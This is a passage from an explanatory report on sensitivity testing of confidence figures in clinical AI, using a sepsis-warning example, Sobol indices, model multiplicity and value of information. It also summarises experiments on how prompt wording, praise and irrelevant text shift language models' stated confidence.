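Developers could also show how uncertain the scores are. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the same training process could have produced many different models, so a model's attributions should arguably reflect that variation. Researchers have tried several approaches but haven't settled on a framework, and it isn't clear what a range around a score should mean.

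### Why language models are harder

The methods above work best when a model has a fixed list of inputs and a single output, and a language model has neither. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, researchers must first choose which output to explain, such as the probability of one token, the probability of the whole answer, or whether the answer is correct. They must also decide what counts as a feature. If a doctor pastes the transfer note into a prompt, the feature could be the whole note, each sentence or each word. If the note repeats a claim, removing one sentence that states it may have little effect, while removing the whole note may have a large one. Examples in the prompt may need their own scores. Integrated gradients also needs many passes through the network for each explanation, and a single pass through a model with a trillion parameters already takes a lot of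 computation.

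## Testing how confidence changes when inputs and assumptions change

In a sensitivity test, somebody changes an input, source or assumption and measures how far the confidence figure moves. The test can include the assumption that 10% of the ward's patients have sepsis, which a chart that scores a patient's inputs would leave out. The tester only needs to be able to rerun the calculation, so the approach works on a short formula, a neural network or a language model. With a language model, the tester can remove documents or reword the prompt.

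### Recomputing the figure under another assumption

A sensitivity test has four steps:

1. Choose what to vary.
2. Choose a plausible range for it.
3. Recompute the confidence figure across that range.
4. Report the lowest and highest figures, and the point at which the decision would change.

Suppose the ward's system gives a warning for 90% of patients who have sepsis and, wrongly, for 10% of those who don't. If 10% of 1,000 patients have sepsis, it flags 90 of the 100 who have it and 90 of the 900 who don't. Half of the warnings are right, which is where the 50% comes from. If only 2% have sepsis, it flags 18 of 20 patients with sepsis and 98 of 980 without it, so about 16% of the warnings are right. For any share b of patients with sepsis, the figure is

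P = 0.9b / (0.9b + 0.1(1 − b))

| Share of patients with sepsis | Confidence figure after a warning |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 2% | 16% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 69% |

The fourth step needs a threshold for the decision. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, considers cases in which one treatment is better above a threshold probability of illness and another is better below it. The threshold depends on the benefits and harms to the patient. Suppose treating a healthy patient does one unit of harm and failing to treat sepsis does four. At probability p, the expected harm is 1 − p from treating and 4p from waiting. These are equal at 20%, so the doctor should treat above 20% and wait below it. The estimated probability of sepsis crosses 20% when 2.7% of patients have sepsis.

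That crossing point is more useful to a doctor than the range from 8% to 69%, because it gives them something specific to check. The answer could depend on a definition. Of the three rates that Dutta and colleagues found under different definitions of sepsis, only the highest, 2.9%, is above 2.7%. (A different definition would also change how many cases the system catches, so a full test would vary that too.)

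The doctor may have to decide before anybody can check the assumptions. Manski describes a rule called minimax regret for people who have no credible way to say how likely each assumption is. Regret is the extra harm an action does compared with the best action under the same assumption. The doctor works out each action's largest regret across the assumptions, then chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest.

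| | Regret if 2% have sepsis | Regret if 10% have sepsis | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Wait | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The rule favours treatment here, even though waiting would be better if the share were 2%. Being wrong about the 10% assumption therefore matters less than one might expect given the drop from 50% to 16%.

### Varying one assumption or all of them

Local sensitivity analysis measures the effect of a small change from one starting point. If the share of patients on the ward with sepsis rises by one percentage point, the confidence figure rises by about 2.7 points when the starting share is 10%, but by about 6.3 points when it is 2%. A local result can therefore be misleading if the starting point is wrong.

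People also often vary one assumption across its whole range and keep the others fixed. Suppose a count on the ward has narrowed the estimated share of patients with sepsis to between 4% and 20%, and the system's two error rates are also uncertain.

| Assumption | Assumed value | Range | Confidence figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who have sepsis | 10% | 4% to 20% | 27% to 69% |
| Healthy patients wrongly flagged | 10% | 5% to 20% | 33% to 67% |
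| Sepsis patients correctly flagged | 90% | 80% to 95% | 47% to 51% |

Some combinations of assumptions reverse the decision to treat, even though every figure in the last column is above 20%. If 4% of patients have sepsis and the system wrongly flags 20% of the others, a flagged patient's chance of having sepsis is 16%, and the doctor should wait. When all three assumptions vary together, that chance ranges from 14% to 83%.

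Global sensitivity analysis varies all the chosen assumptions together across their ranges. *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) uses geometry to show how much is missed by varying one input at a time. If three inputs are the dimensions of a cube, moving one at a time from the centre can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. All the points reached lie within a sphere that fills about half of the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills 0.25% of the space, so almost all combinations remain unexplored, including those in which several assumptions are badly wrong at once.

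*Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli, 2024) gives an example with two medical tests and a disease. It uses a Bayesian network, which calculates probabilities from a diagram of variables and a table of conditional probabilities for each one. Raising the probability that one test alone is positive hardly changes the probability of disease, with local sensitivities of 0.015 and 0.060 for the two tests, but raising both probabilities increases it steeply.

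### Sobol indices

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide the variation in a model's output among its inputs. For independent inputs, the first-order index of input xᵢ is

Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y)

To calculate the first-order sensitivity index of an input xᵢ, researchers fix xᵢ at one value, average the output y over all the other inputs, and repeat this for other values of xᵢ. The index is the variance of those averages divided by the total variance of y. Saltelli and colleagues explain it as the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if somebody learned the true value of xᵢ.

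The total index also includes the effects that xᵢ has only in combination with other inputs:

STᵢ = E[Var(y | all inputs except xᵢ)] / Var(y)

Researchers fix every input except xᵢ, measure how much y still varies, and average the result over the values of the fixed inputs.

For example, let y = a + b + ab, where a and b are independent and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1.

| a | b | y |
|---|---|---|
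| +1 | +1 | 3 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 |

The average of y is 0 and its variance is (9 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3. When a is +1, y averages 1, and when a is −1, it averages −1. These averages have a variance of 1, so the first-order index of a is 1/3. The total index of a depends on the variance that remains when b is fixed. When b is +1, y is either 3 or −1, with a variance of 4. When b is −1, y is always −1, with a variance of 0. These variances average 2, so the total index of a is 2/3. By symmetry, b has the same two indices.

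The first-order indices add up to 2/3, and the remaining third comes from the interaction between a and b. The total indices add up to 4/3 because each includes the whole interaction. Shapley values would split the interaction equally, so each input would get 1/2. As *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) explains, total indices add up to exactly 1 only when the inputs don't interact. Changing one input at a time from a = b = −1 would show no effect from either.

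An input with a high first-order index is worth measuring more accurately. If an input's total index is very low, developers can fix that input at any reasonable value with little effect on the output.

Indices for the confidence figure can still fail to show how the assumptions affect the decision. Suppose the share of patients with sepsis is equally likely to be 10% or 4%, and the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged is equally likely to be 10% or 20%. The first-order indices for the confidence figure are 0.66 and 0.32, and the interaction accounts for only 1% of the variance. Yet the doctor's decision changes from "treat" to "wait" only when both assumptions take their less favourable values, 4% and 20%. The other three combinations all give "treat". This is the same pattern as in the table for y, so when the output is the decision, each assumption has a first-order index of 1/3 and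 a total index of 2/3. A developer who wants to know what could change a decision should calculate the indices for the decision.

Local and global methods can also rank inputs very differently in larger models. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli built a network from 30,985 responses to a European survey about the COVID-19 pandemic and varied 55 of its probabilities. The rank correlation between local sensitivity and the Sobol indices was only about 0.5. The probability with the second-highest local sensitivity had Sobol indices of roughly 0.0001, so anyone relying on the local ranking would have spent time refining a number that hardly mattered. The calculation gave each probability the same variance, and a different choice would have changed the indices.

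Many sensitivity analyses still vary only one input at a time. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 2012 to 2017 in 19 subject areas and concluded that 42% failed to explore the inputs properly. They found that 34% of the papers varied one input at a time, 41% used a global method, and the rest had no sensitivity analysis or an unclear one. Varying one input at a time is adequate for linear models, but only 7% of the papers clearly used a linear model. The review covers modelling in general and is several years old, so it doesn't show how often developers of medical AI make this mistake.

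Saltelli and colleagues suggest some reasons why people tend to change one input at a time. Doing so makes it obvious which input caused a change in the result. Global methods require more statistical training, and they may produce a wider range of results than the people who commissioned the model want to see.

### The choice of model as an assumption

A confidence figure also depends on which model the developers chose. Researchers use the term "predictive multiplicity" for cases where several models perform about equally well but give the same person different predictions. Testing for it means replacing the whole model and recomputing the figure.

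In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) studied disagreement between models using 1,500 models for medical images. In the main experiments, they trained 50 models for each of 20 combinations of dataset and network design. The 50 models differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. In one set of blood cell models, at least one of the 50 disagreed with the others on 1.2% of the images, compared with 50% in one set of breast ultrasound models.

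The 50% figure needs some caution, because an image counts even if only one model disagrees. The models may also have differed in quality. Lockfisch and colleagues treated them as equivalent because, with two exceptions, a statistical test found no significant difference in their accuracy. But in one set of ultrasound models, accuracy differed by up to 16%. A test that misses so large a gap has little power, so some of the disagreement may come from less accurate models.

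*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) found less disagreement among models built as alternatives to a tool that prisons in Catalonia use to estimate whether people will return to prison. The study compared 78 models on the 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random agreed about a randomly chosen person 91% of the time, and all 78 made the same prediction for nearly 70% of people. The models disagreed mostly about people close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo suggest that disagreement may have been low partly because they limited the differences in error rates between groups and required that adverse facts never lower a person's estimated risk. Earlier studies without such requirements often found more disagreement.

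Models that agree can still be wrong. The models that Singh and Castillo started from had a balanced accuracy of about 70% (the average of the accuracies for people who returned and people who didn't), so the 78 models often made the same mistakes. The models also gave quite different weights to the same facts about a person, so explanations of two models that agree on a prediction may list different dependencies. A doctor who sees only one model's dependencies cannot tell which ones another good model would share.

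Many tests of multiplicity compare only the predicted classes, but the probabilities can vary too. The five thrombosis models in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* show that whether this variation affects a decision depends on where the threshold is. The models gave one patient risks from 0.03 to 0.37, all above 0.02, a common threshold for diagnosing thrombosis. Another patient's risks ranged only from 0.00 to 0.10 but fell on both sides of the threshold. Two of the models were poorly calibrated, which explains part of the spread. The other three gave the second patient risks of 0.011, 0.012 and 0.028, so the choice of model could still change the decision.

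Barreñada and colleagues measured how often their ovarian tumour models disagreed about whether a patient's risk reached 10%, the threshold they used for surgery. With 10,000 training patients, changing only the training sample put an average of 1% of models on the opposite side of the threshold from the majority. The average rose to 11% when the modelling choices, measurements and hospitals also varied. With the same variation but only 400 training patients, it was 12%, so collecting much more data of the same kind hardly reduced the disagreement.

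### Finding the test most likely to change the decision

A sensitivity test can show that a missing result would move the confidence figure. Whether the doctor should order the test depends on whether the result could change what they do. The value of information measures this as the expected harm that the result would avoid:

VOI = min L(d) − Σ P(r) min L(d | r)

L(d) is the expected harm of decision d. The first term is the lowest expected harm without the test. In the sum, P(r) is the probability of test result r, and L(d | r) is the expected harm of d once the doctor knows that result.

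For the patient with a 50% chance of sepsis, the expected harm is 0.5 from treating and 2 from waiting, so the doctor would treat. Suppose two more tests are available, with errors unrelated to the evidence the system has already used.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive in patients with sepsis | 80% | 95% |
| Positive in patients without sepsis | 30% | 20% |
| Chance of sepsis after a positive result | 73% | 83% |
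| Chance of sepsis after a negative result | 22% | 6% |
| Decision after a negative result | Treat | Wait |
| Expected harm with the test | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Value of information | 0 | 0.3 |

Test A can move the confidence figure by more than 20 points in either direction, but it has no value here because the doctor would treat whatever the result. Test B comes back negative 42.5% of the time, and a negative result would change the decision. It is worth ordering if its downsides, including the harm from any delay, total less than 0.3. A display that ranked tests by how far they could move the figure would also put B first, but it would make A look worth doing when it isn't.

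The same calculation works for assumptions. Suppose the share of patients with sepsis is equally likely to be 2% or 10%. Counting past cases to find out which is correct would reduce expected harm by about 0.09 for each patient who gets a warning. That is less than the value of test B for one patient, but the hospital needs to count only once, and every later patient benefits.

Some systems choose tests by how much they would reduce entropy, which ignores the decision. Test A would remove 0.19 bits on average, yet its value is zero. *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (2025) points out that an informative result can also increase entropy, so a score that rewards low entropy may undervalue the test. For example, entropy goes up if a result raises the chance of disease from 10% to 60%. The paper instead uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the result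 moves the probabilities. If the probabilities are consistent, the two measures are equal when averaged over all possible results. The choice between them matters for single results, or when a system's estimates are inconsistent. Neither measure accounts for the treatment threshold.

A free test can't increase the expected harm for a doctor who works with one probability, because the doctor can ignore the result. *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (2026) analyses an exception called dilation, which can arise when a doctor works with a range of probabilities. For example, if nobody knows how a new blood marker relates to sepsis, either result could widen the doctor's range. The paper proves that such a test, even if free, makes the doctor's position worse for at least one result and better for none.

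### Sliders, tornado charts and ranges for each scenario

Developers can show the results of these tests in a what-if tool, where the user changes an input with a slider or box and sees how the model's confidence changes. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) describes several medical systems with this feature. In one of them, users choose a type of laboratory test, enter a value for it, and see how the predicted risk and its confidence would change.

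What-if tools are easy to misread. A participant quoted in the paper described changing the drugs and doses of a patient with hypertension to see the effect on blood pressure. An ordinary prediction model cannot show that effect. As with a counterfactual, the new prediction is for a different patient who already takes those drugs, and patients on stronger drugs often have worse blood pressure to begin with. Users are less likely to misread a slider for the share of patients with sepsis in this way, because nobody would mistake it for a treatment.

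A tornado chart shows the effect of each assumption as a horizontal bar, with the longest at the top. In the ward example, the bar for the share of patients with sepsis would be the longest, running from 27% to 69%, and the bar for the share of sepsis cases the system catches would be the shortest, running from 47% to 51%. Saltelli and colleagues found that medical papers often use these charts with tests that change one assumption at a time. Such a chart would not show that changing two assumptions together could lower the figure to 16%. Adding a line at the 20% threshold might even make the decision look safer than it is, since none of the bars would reach it.

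A list of scenarios can include combinations of changed assumptions. For example, the display could show "50% as assumed, 27% if sepsis is rarer here, 16% if false alarms are also more common". A list is easier to read than a set of sliders, but the user sees only the combinations that the developers chose.

*Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* supports what-if tools with examples of existing systems and comments from its participants. This is evidence that people want such tools, but it doesn't show whether the tools make users less likely to follow wrong advice. Riley and colleagues suggest building the uncertainty of a risk estimate into the tool that calculates it. They also warn that discussing this uncertainty with patients is difficult and sometimes unwise, and that more research is needed on how best to present it.

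### Altered inputs may describe impossible patients

If a tester raises a patient's lactate to a dangerous level and leaves everything else normal, the altered record may describe someone who could not exist. The model was not trained on such patients, so its confidence figure means little.

Correlated inputs also distort Sobol indices. Suppose the output is the sum of two inputs with the same variance and a correlation of ρ. *An approximation theoretic perspective of Sobol' indices with dependent variables* (2018) gives each input a first-order index of (1 + ρ)/2 and the interaction an index of −ρ. With a correlation of 0.8, these are 0.9, 0.9 and −0.8. They add up to 1, but a negative share of the variance makes no sense, and a sum has no interaction between its inputs. The total index of each input is 0.1, far below its first-order index of 0.9. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical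 sciences* (2020) lists total indices smaller than first-order indices among the problems that correlated inputs can cause.

Testers can avoid creating many impossible patients by changing related inputs together or using combinations from real records. Researchers have also extended the indices to related inputs. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) uses two pairs of first-order and total indices for each input, one that includes its correlations with other inputs and one that excludes them. If lactate had a high index only in the first pair, the model would be responding to something that usually accompanies lactate. *Sobol' indices for problems defined in non-rectangular domains* (2016) notes that one such method removes the correlations by processing the inputs in order, but the results depend on which order the researcher picks.

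The objection that these tests can create impossible combinations applies less to tests of assumptions. Changing the assumed share of patients with sepsis from 10% to 2% leaves the patient's readings unchanged and describes an ordinary ward. Changing only that share can still create an impossible combination, because a ward with fewer sepsis cases may have a different mix of other illnesses and so a different rate of false alarms.

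### The test covers only what somebody thought to vary

Saltelli and colleagues point out that a sensitivity analysis tests only the assumptions chosen for it. Even the 594 scenarios of Barreñada and colleagues all used the same six predictors, and the researchers say they probably underestimated the uncertainty. A narrow range of results can therefore mean either that the figure is stable or that the testers left out an assumption that matters. The results also depend on how far the testers vary each assumption. A developer who assumes that between 9% and 11% of patients have sepsis will get a reassuring answer because that range is so narrow.

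Saltelli and colleagues recommend sensitivity auditing for models that inform policy. Auditors examine how people built the model as well as its numbers, and check whether anyone has overstated or understated the uncertainty of an input to get the result they wanted. Global tests may also help, since running a model on unusual combinations of inputs often exposes errors. Auditors can still miss things, so developers should report the range of results together with the assumptions they kept fixed. A doctor who sees that the test kept the sepsis rate fixed at 10% can ask how many patients on the ward actually have sepsis.

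## Experiments on what language models' confidence depends on

Testers can change any part of a language model's prompt, including the instructions, the question and any documents. If the model has open weights, meaning anyone can download its parameters, testers can also change the values the network computes as it runs. Researchers have mostly studied the confidence that models state, because many commercial systems don't show users the internal probabilities.

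### Changes that should move confidence and changes that should not

Suppose a doctor gives a model a patient's record and asks for a diagnosis and a confidence figure. If the doctor deletes a note that reports a suspected infection, the evidence for sepsis is weaker, so the model's confidence in sepsis should fall. Its confidence should stay the same if the doctor only rewords the request. If the model answers "sepsis" on one run and "pneumonia" on the next, it should rarely be equally confident in both, but it should be as confident in "sepsis" as in "the patient has sepsis".

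Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, turned these expectations into three measures:

- **Robustness** is how little the confidence figure changes when the instruction is reworded, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". The question itself stays fixed, and the comparison includes only answers with the same meaning.
- **Stability** is how little the figure changes between differently worded answers that mean the same thing.
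- **Sensitivity** is how much further apart the figures are for answers with different meanings than for answers with the same meaning.

The first two equal one minus the average standard deviation of the figures, so 1 means no change at all. Xia and colleagues applied the measures to ten ways of producing a confidence figure and 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. For robustness they used ten wordings of the instruction, and for the other two measures they sampled ten answers to each question. These are the averages for four of the methods on PopQA, a set of factual questions:

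| Source of the confidence figure | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Probability of "True" when asked if the answer is true | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Classifier that reads the network's values after the question | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Stated confidence hardly changed when it should have stayed the same, but it also hardly changed when the meaning of the answer did. Both results could have the same cause, since a model that always gives 95% would score perfectly on robustness and stability and zero on sensitivity. The rewordings were also mild, so they are weak evidence of how stated confidence would change with a different style of request.

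Low sensitivity is a warning sign, but zero sensitivity is sometimes right, since two different wrong answers can deserve the same low confidence figure. The classifier in the last row has zero sensitivity because it never reads the answer and judges only how likely the model is to get the question right. Even so, its figures had an AUROC of 0.82 on these questions and were among the best calibrated. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues found that a figure based only on question difficulty was almost perfectly calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.83. Good calibration and discrimination across many questions therefore don't show that a figure depends on the answer beside it.

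### Praise, criticism and irrelevant text

In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put short remarks in front of questions and asked three models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Some remarks criticised the model's last answer, some praised the model as a genius, and some were irrelevant, such as a sentence about discussing philosophy with a toaster. Zhang and colleagues also tried instructing the models to report confidence that matched their internal probabilities.

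| Added text | Average stated confidence | Correlation with token confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Approval | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Instruction to match internal probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

All three kinds of remark, even criticism, raised stated confidence. The increases were small, equivalent to two to four percentage points, and the evidence was stronger for praise (p = 0.001) than for criticism (p = 0.028) or irrelevant remarks (p = 0.021). The drop in correlation between stated confidence and the model's own probabilities matters more. The correlation was already weak and fell by half after praise, so stated confidence became an even poorer guide to which answers those probabilities favoured. The instruction to match the probabilities made no significant difference.

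The three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and, judging by their names, are base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into an assistant. An assistant might respond differently to praise. In Zhang and colleagues' wider comparison of 30 models, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was larger for assistants (0.287) than for base models (0.191).

A model's stated confidence can also depend on how the prompt asks for it. Prompts often include worked examples, each with an answer and a confidence score, to show the model what format to use. Zhang and colleagues varied the scores in these examples. When two examples had the same score, the model's own scores bunched together. When one example had a very high score, the model mostly gave scores from 8 to 10. An example chosen only to show the format may therefore influence the model's confidence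 scores.

In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) found that longer irrelevant text had a much larger effect. They had Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model that writes out long working before it answers, solve maths problems, and then removed the last 64 tokens of its working. They gave the model the unfinished working and asked how confident it was. They repeated the request with different text in front of the problem, either part of Shakespeare's plays or an earlier conversation about other problems. The table gives the share of cases in which the model chose the highest confidence score.

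| Text in front of the problem when the model rated its confidence | Working written without extra text | Working written after long irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 41.2% |
| 128 tokens of Shakespeare | 68.0% | 48.2% |
| About 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare | 90.4% | 85.4% |
| Earlier conversation | 78.4% | 64.4% |

The reasoning is identical within each column, so better reasoning cannot explain the increase. The model also stopped checking its work sooner. When Rodionov and colleagues let it continue from the cut instead of asking for its confidence, it finished within the next 64 tokens in 46% of cases with the long Shakespeare text and 21% without it.

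A user would want confidence to fall here, because the extra text tends to make answers worse. On 400 olympiad problems, it lowered accuracy from 74.5% to 67.8% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 73.8% to 64.0% for gpt-oss-120b. The confidence test used different models and problems, so these results don't show how overconfident any one model became. Shakespeare is also an extreme choice of extra text. A long patient record with only a few lines relevant to sepsis might have a similar effect, but these experiments didn't include one.

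Researchers showed in 2025 that adversarial changes to a prompt, which are meant to mislead, can also shift a model's stated confidence. If an irrelevant remark can change that figure, it offers little protection against someone who searches for the most effective remark.

### Where stated confidence is formed

A model might work out its confidence in an answer only when asked, or it might do so as soon as it has written the answer and report the result later. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model with 27 billion parameters. Their prompt contained a trivia question, the model's answer, a line break, and then the request for a confidence rating.

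Researchers compared the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token in each layer. In an activation swap, researchers run a model on two questions and copy the activations at one token from the first run into the second. If the confidence in the second run then moves towards that of the first, although the second question and its answer are unchanged, the copied activations carry information about confidence.

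When Kumaran and colleagues copied activations from the line break after the answer, those from a low-confidence run lowered the confidence in a high-confidence run, and those from a high-confidence run raised it in a low-confidence run. They also swapped activations between runs with similar confidence, to measure the disturbance that any foreign activations cause, and the directional effect was larger than this disturbance. Swaps at the next token had no such directional effect.

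The model processes text in order, so at the line break it has not yet read the request for a rating and must form its assessment without being asked. Kumaran and colleagues also prevented the model from looking back at certain tokens when it gave its rating. When they blocked the question and answer, about 10% of ratings changed, no more than when they blocked an unimportant token. When they blocked the line break, up to about 21% changed. The model seems to retrieve a stored assessment more than it rereads its answer. However, blocking the line break had this effect only with a short prompt and made no difference with a longer one, possibly because the information could also travel through the many tokens in between.

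The stored assessment is also more than a summary of token probabilities. Six measures of the answer's token probabilities together accounted for 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break accounted for 38%. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the difference as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. This helps explain why stated and token confidence can differ for the same answer. But these results don't show users which facts the evaluation used, and neither set of measurements explains most of the variation.

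The main pattern also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. In Magistral, disrupting the activations at the line break alone had little effect, apparently because the model also stored information about its confidence throughout its reasoning. Kumaran and colleagues consider retrieval the main route in the settings they tested, but say others may contribute. They did not trace the effects of praise or irrelevant text. Since such text comes before the answer, it could change the model's assessment itself, not just how the model reports it.

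### Components that inflate confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a language model's network that make its stated confidence too high. They had two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, they wrote a second prompt that replaced it with the correct answer and changed nothing else. They then traced which connections in the network contributed to the difference in confidence between the two prompts.

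They measured that difference by the gap between the model's internal scores for high ratings, such as 90, and low ratings, such as 10. In this analysis, Qwen's network has 527,743 connections and Llama's has 693,267. Removing the 3,000 most important connections eliminated between 74% and 79% of the signal for high confidence. Most of the components that mattered were in the middle and later layers, and for each model they were largely the same across three sets of questions.

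Zhao and colleagues then adjusted the ten most important components while the models rated all their answers, right and wrong. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. On PopQA, the best setting for each model lowered the error from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.018 for Llama. In a check on the larger Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 0.647 to 0.068.

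These are large improvements in calibration, but discrimination may be no better, since a model that gave every answer the same low rating could also achieve a very small calibration error. Zhao and colleagues also found the components using only cases in which the models' confidence fell sharply when the correct answer replaced their own wrong answer. Some of the components may therefore favour answers the model would have given anyway, which is a narrower fault than general overconfidence.

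### Whether confidence affects what a model does

The factors that change a model's stated confidence matter only to people who read it, unless that confidence is connected with the model's decisions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tests this connection in decisions about whether to answer. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The researchers recorded token confidence and stated confidence for each answer, then asked the same questions again with an extra option to abstain.

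The models abstained mostly on questions where their confidence had been low. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the other factors the researchers considered, such as how easily a search could find relevant information. Stated confidence improved the prediction even after they accounted for token confidence, although it was worse than token confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

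Such a correlation could arise because hard questions cause both low confidence and abstention. Kumaran and colleagues therefore changed confidence directly in Gemma, the one model whose activations they altered. They subtracted the average activations of 25 low-confidence runs from the average of 25 high-confidence runs, then added or subtracted a small multiple of the difference while the model answered. The model abstained less often when they added it and more often when they subtracted it.

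This is better evidence of a causal effect than the correlation, but the adjustment changed more than confidence in the answer. The researchers chose the high- and low-confidence runs by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining, so the adjustment also contained some of the model's inclination to abstain. They tried to use statistical analysis to separate a change in confidence from a change in the decision rule, and attributed most of the effect to confidence. But the measure of confidence in that analysis also included the probability the model gave to abstaining.

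If the result holds, changes that inflate confidence could also affect which questions a model answers. A hospital might instruct a model to refer a case to a doctor whenever its confidence is below 70%. Kumaran and colleagues found that models respond to such thresholds. Irrelevant text that raises confidence from 65% to 75% would then stop the model from referring the case, and nobody would see the confidence figure to question it. This effect is plausible but untested, because the experiments on irrelevant text and those on abstention used different models and tasks.

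### Tracing confidence to sources

When a model reads several documents, most of its confidence may depend on one of them. The simplest test is to remove one document at a time, ask again, and record how far the confidence figure falls, but this fails when documents repeat each other.

In an invented example, a model reads a patient's documents and gives a confidence of 0.85 that the patient has sepsis. Two of the notes report a suspected infection, but whoever wrote the second copied that from the first.

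| Notes that the model reads | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.85 |
| First only | 0.84 |
| Second only | 0.84 |
| Neither | 0.55 |

Removing either note lowers the figure by 0.01, so a display based on this test would make both look unimportant. Removing both lowers it by 0.30. The test correctly predicts what would happen if one note went missing, but a doctor is more likely to wonder whether the patient had an infection. If the first note is wrong, so is the second, and 0.55 is the more relevant figure.

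Testers could remove documents in pairs. Twenty documents make 190 pairs, which is feasible, but the test would fail again if there were a third copy of the note. Shapley values would split the total drop equally and give each note 0.15. These scores would show that the notes matter, but not that they depend on each other. Two independent notes that each raised the model's confidence by 0.15 would get the same scores, even though an error in one would not affect the other.

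A better test simultaneously removes all the documents that make the same claim. Someone has to decide which documents to group, and similar wording is only a clue. Two doctors may write nearly the same sentence after examining the patient separately, while a copied claim may be reworded. Checking dates or calling the hospital that wrote the first note can help.

In this example, the model handled the copy well, because a second note with no new information barely raised its confidence. The first note raises the odds of sepsis from about 1.2 to 5.25, a factor of 4.3. If a model treated the copy as independent evidence, it would apply the same factor again, giving odds of about 22.6, or a confidence of 0.96. Removing one note would then lower the confidence by 0.12, so a doctor would see what looked like two useful sources, even though the model had counted one source twice.

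Removing a document also makes the prompt shorter. In the experiment by Rodionov and colleagues, adding 128 tokens of irrelevant text raised the share of top confidence ratings from 62% to 68%. Confidence may therefore fall after a removal only because the prompt is shorter. Testers can check this by replacing the document with irrelevant text of the same length. They should also repeat each request if the model's output varies at random, since a drop of 0.01 could easily be noise.

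### Explaining uncertainty through conflicts in the evidence

Removing documents produces numbers, but a fact-checker may want a sentence that explains why the model is unsure. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that writes such explanations from conflicts and agreements in the evidence. The method is called CLUE, but it is unrelated to the CLUE method for finding counterfactuals. The model reads a claim and two pieces of evidence, and the method then proceeds in three stages.

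1. **Measuring uncertainty.** The model computes a probability for each of three verdicts, which are that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral. The entropy of these probabilities is the uncertainty. For probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it is 1.30 bits, compared with a maximum of 1.58 bits for three equally likely verdicts.
2. **Finding passages that agree or conflict.** The method compares the claim with each piece of evidence and the two pieces of evidence with each other. It uses attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on one token when it processes another, and takes them from the part of the final layer that matters most for the verdict. Groups of strongly linked tokens become pairs of passages. GPT-4o then labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
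3. **Writing the explanation.** The three pairs with the highest scores go into the prompt, and the model gives its verdict and explains how these passages affect its confidence. In a second version, the researchers also reduce the model's attention to all other text while it writes.

For example, an experiment might show that a model is unsure whether a vitamin prevents infection because one trial reported fewer infections and another reported no difference. A fact-checker could then compare the two trials, but wouldn't know to do so from an uncertainty score alone, such as 1.30 bits.

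A weakness of the method is that its second stage selects passages by their importance for the verdict rather than for the uncertainty. A passage that settles the verdict without adding any doubt could therefore appear in the explanation as a source of uncertainty. The labels also don't record where a passage comes from. If one document copies another, the method would detect agreement between them and could present it as a reason for confidence.

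### Testing whether the explanations are faithful

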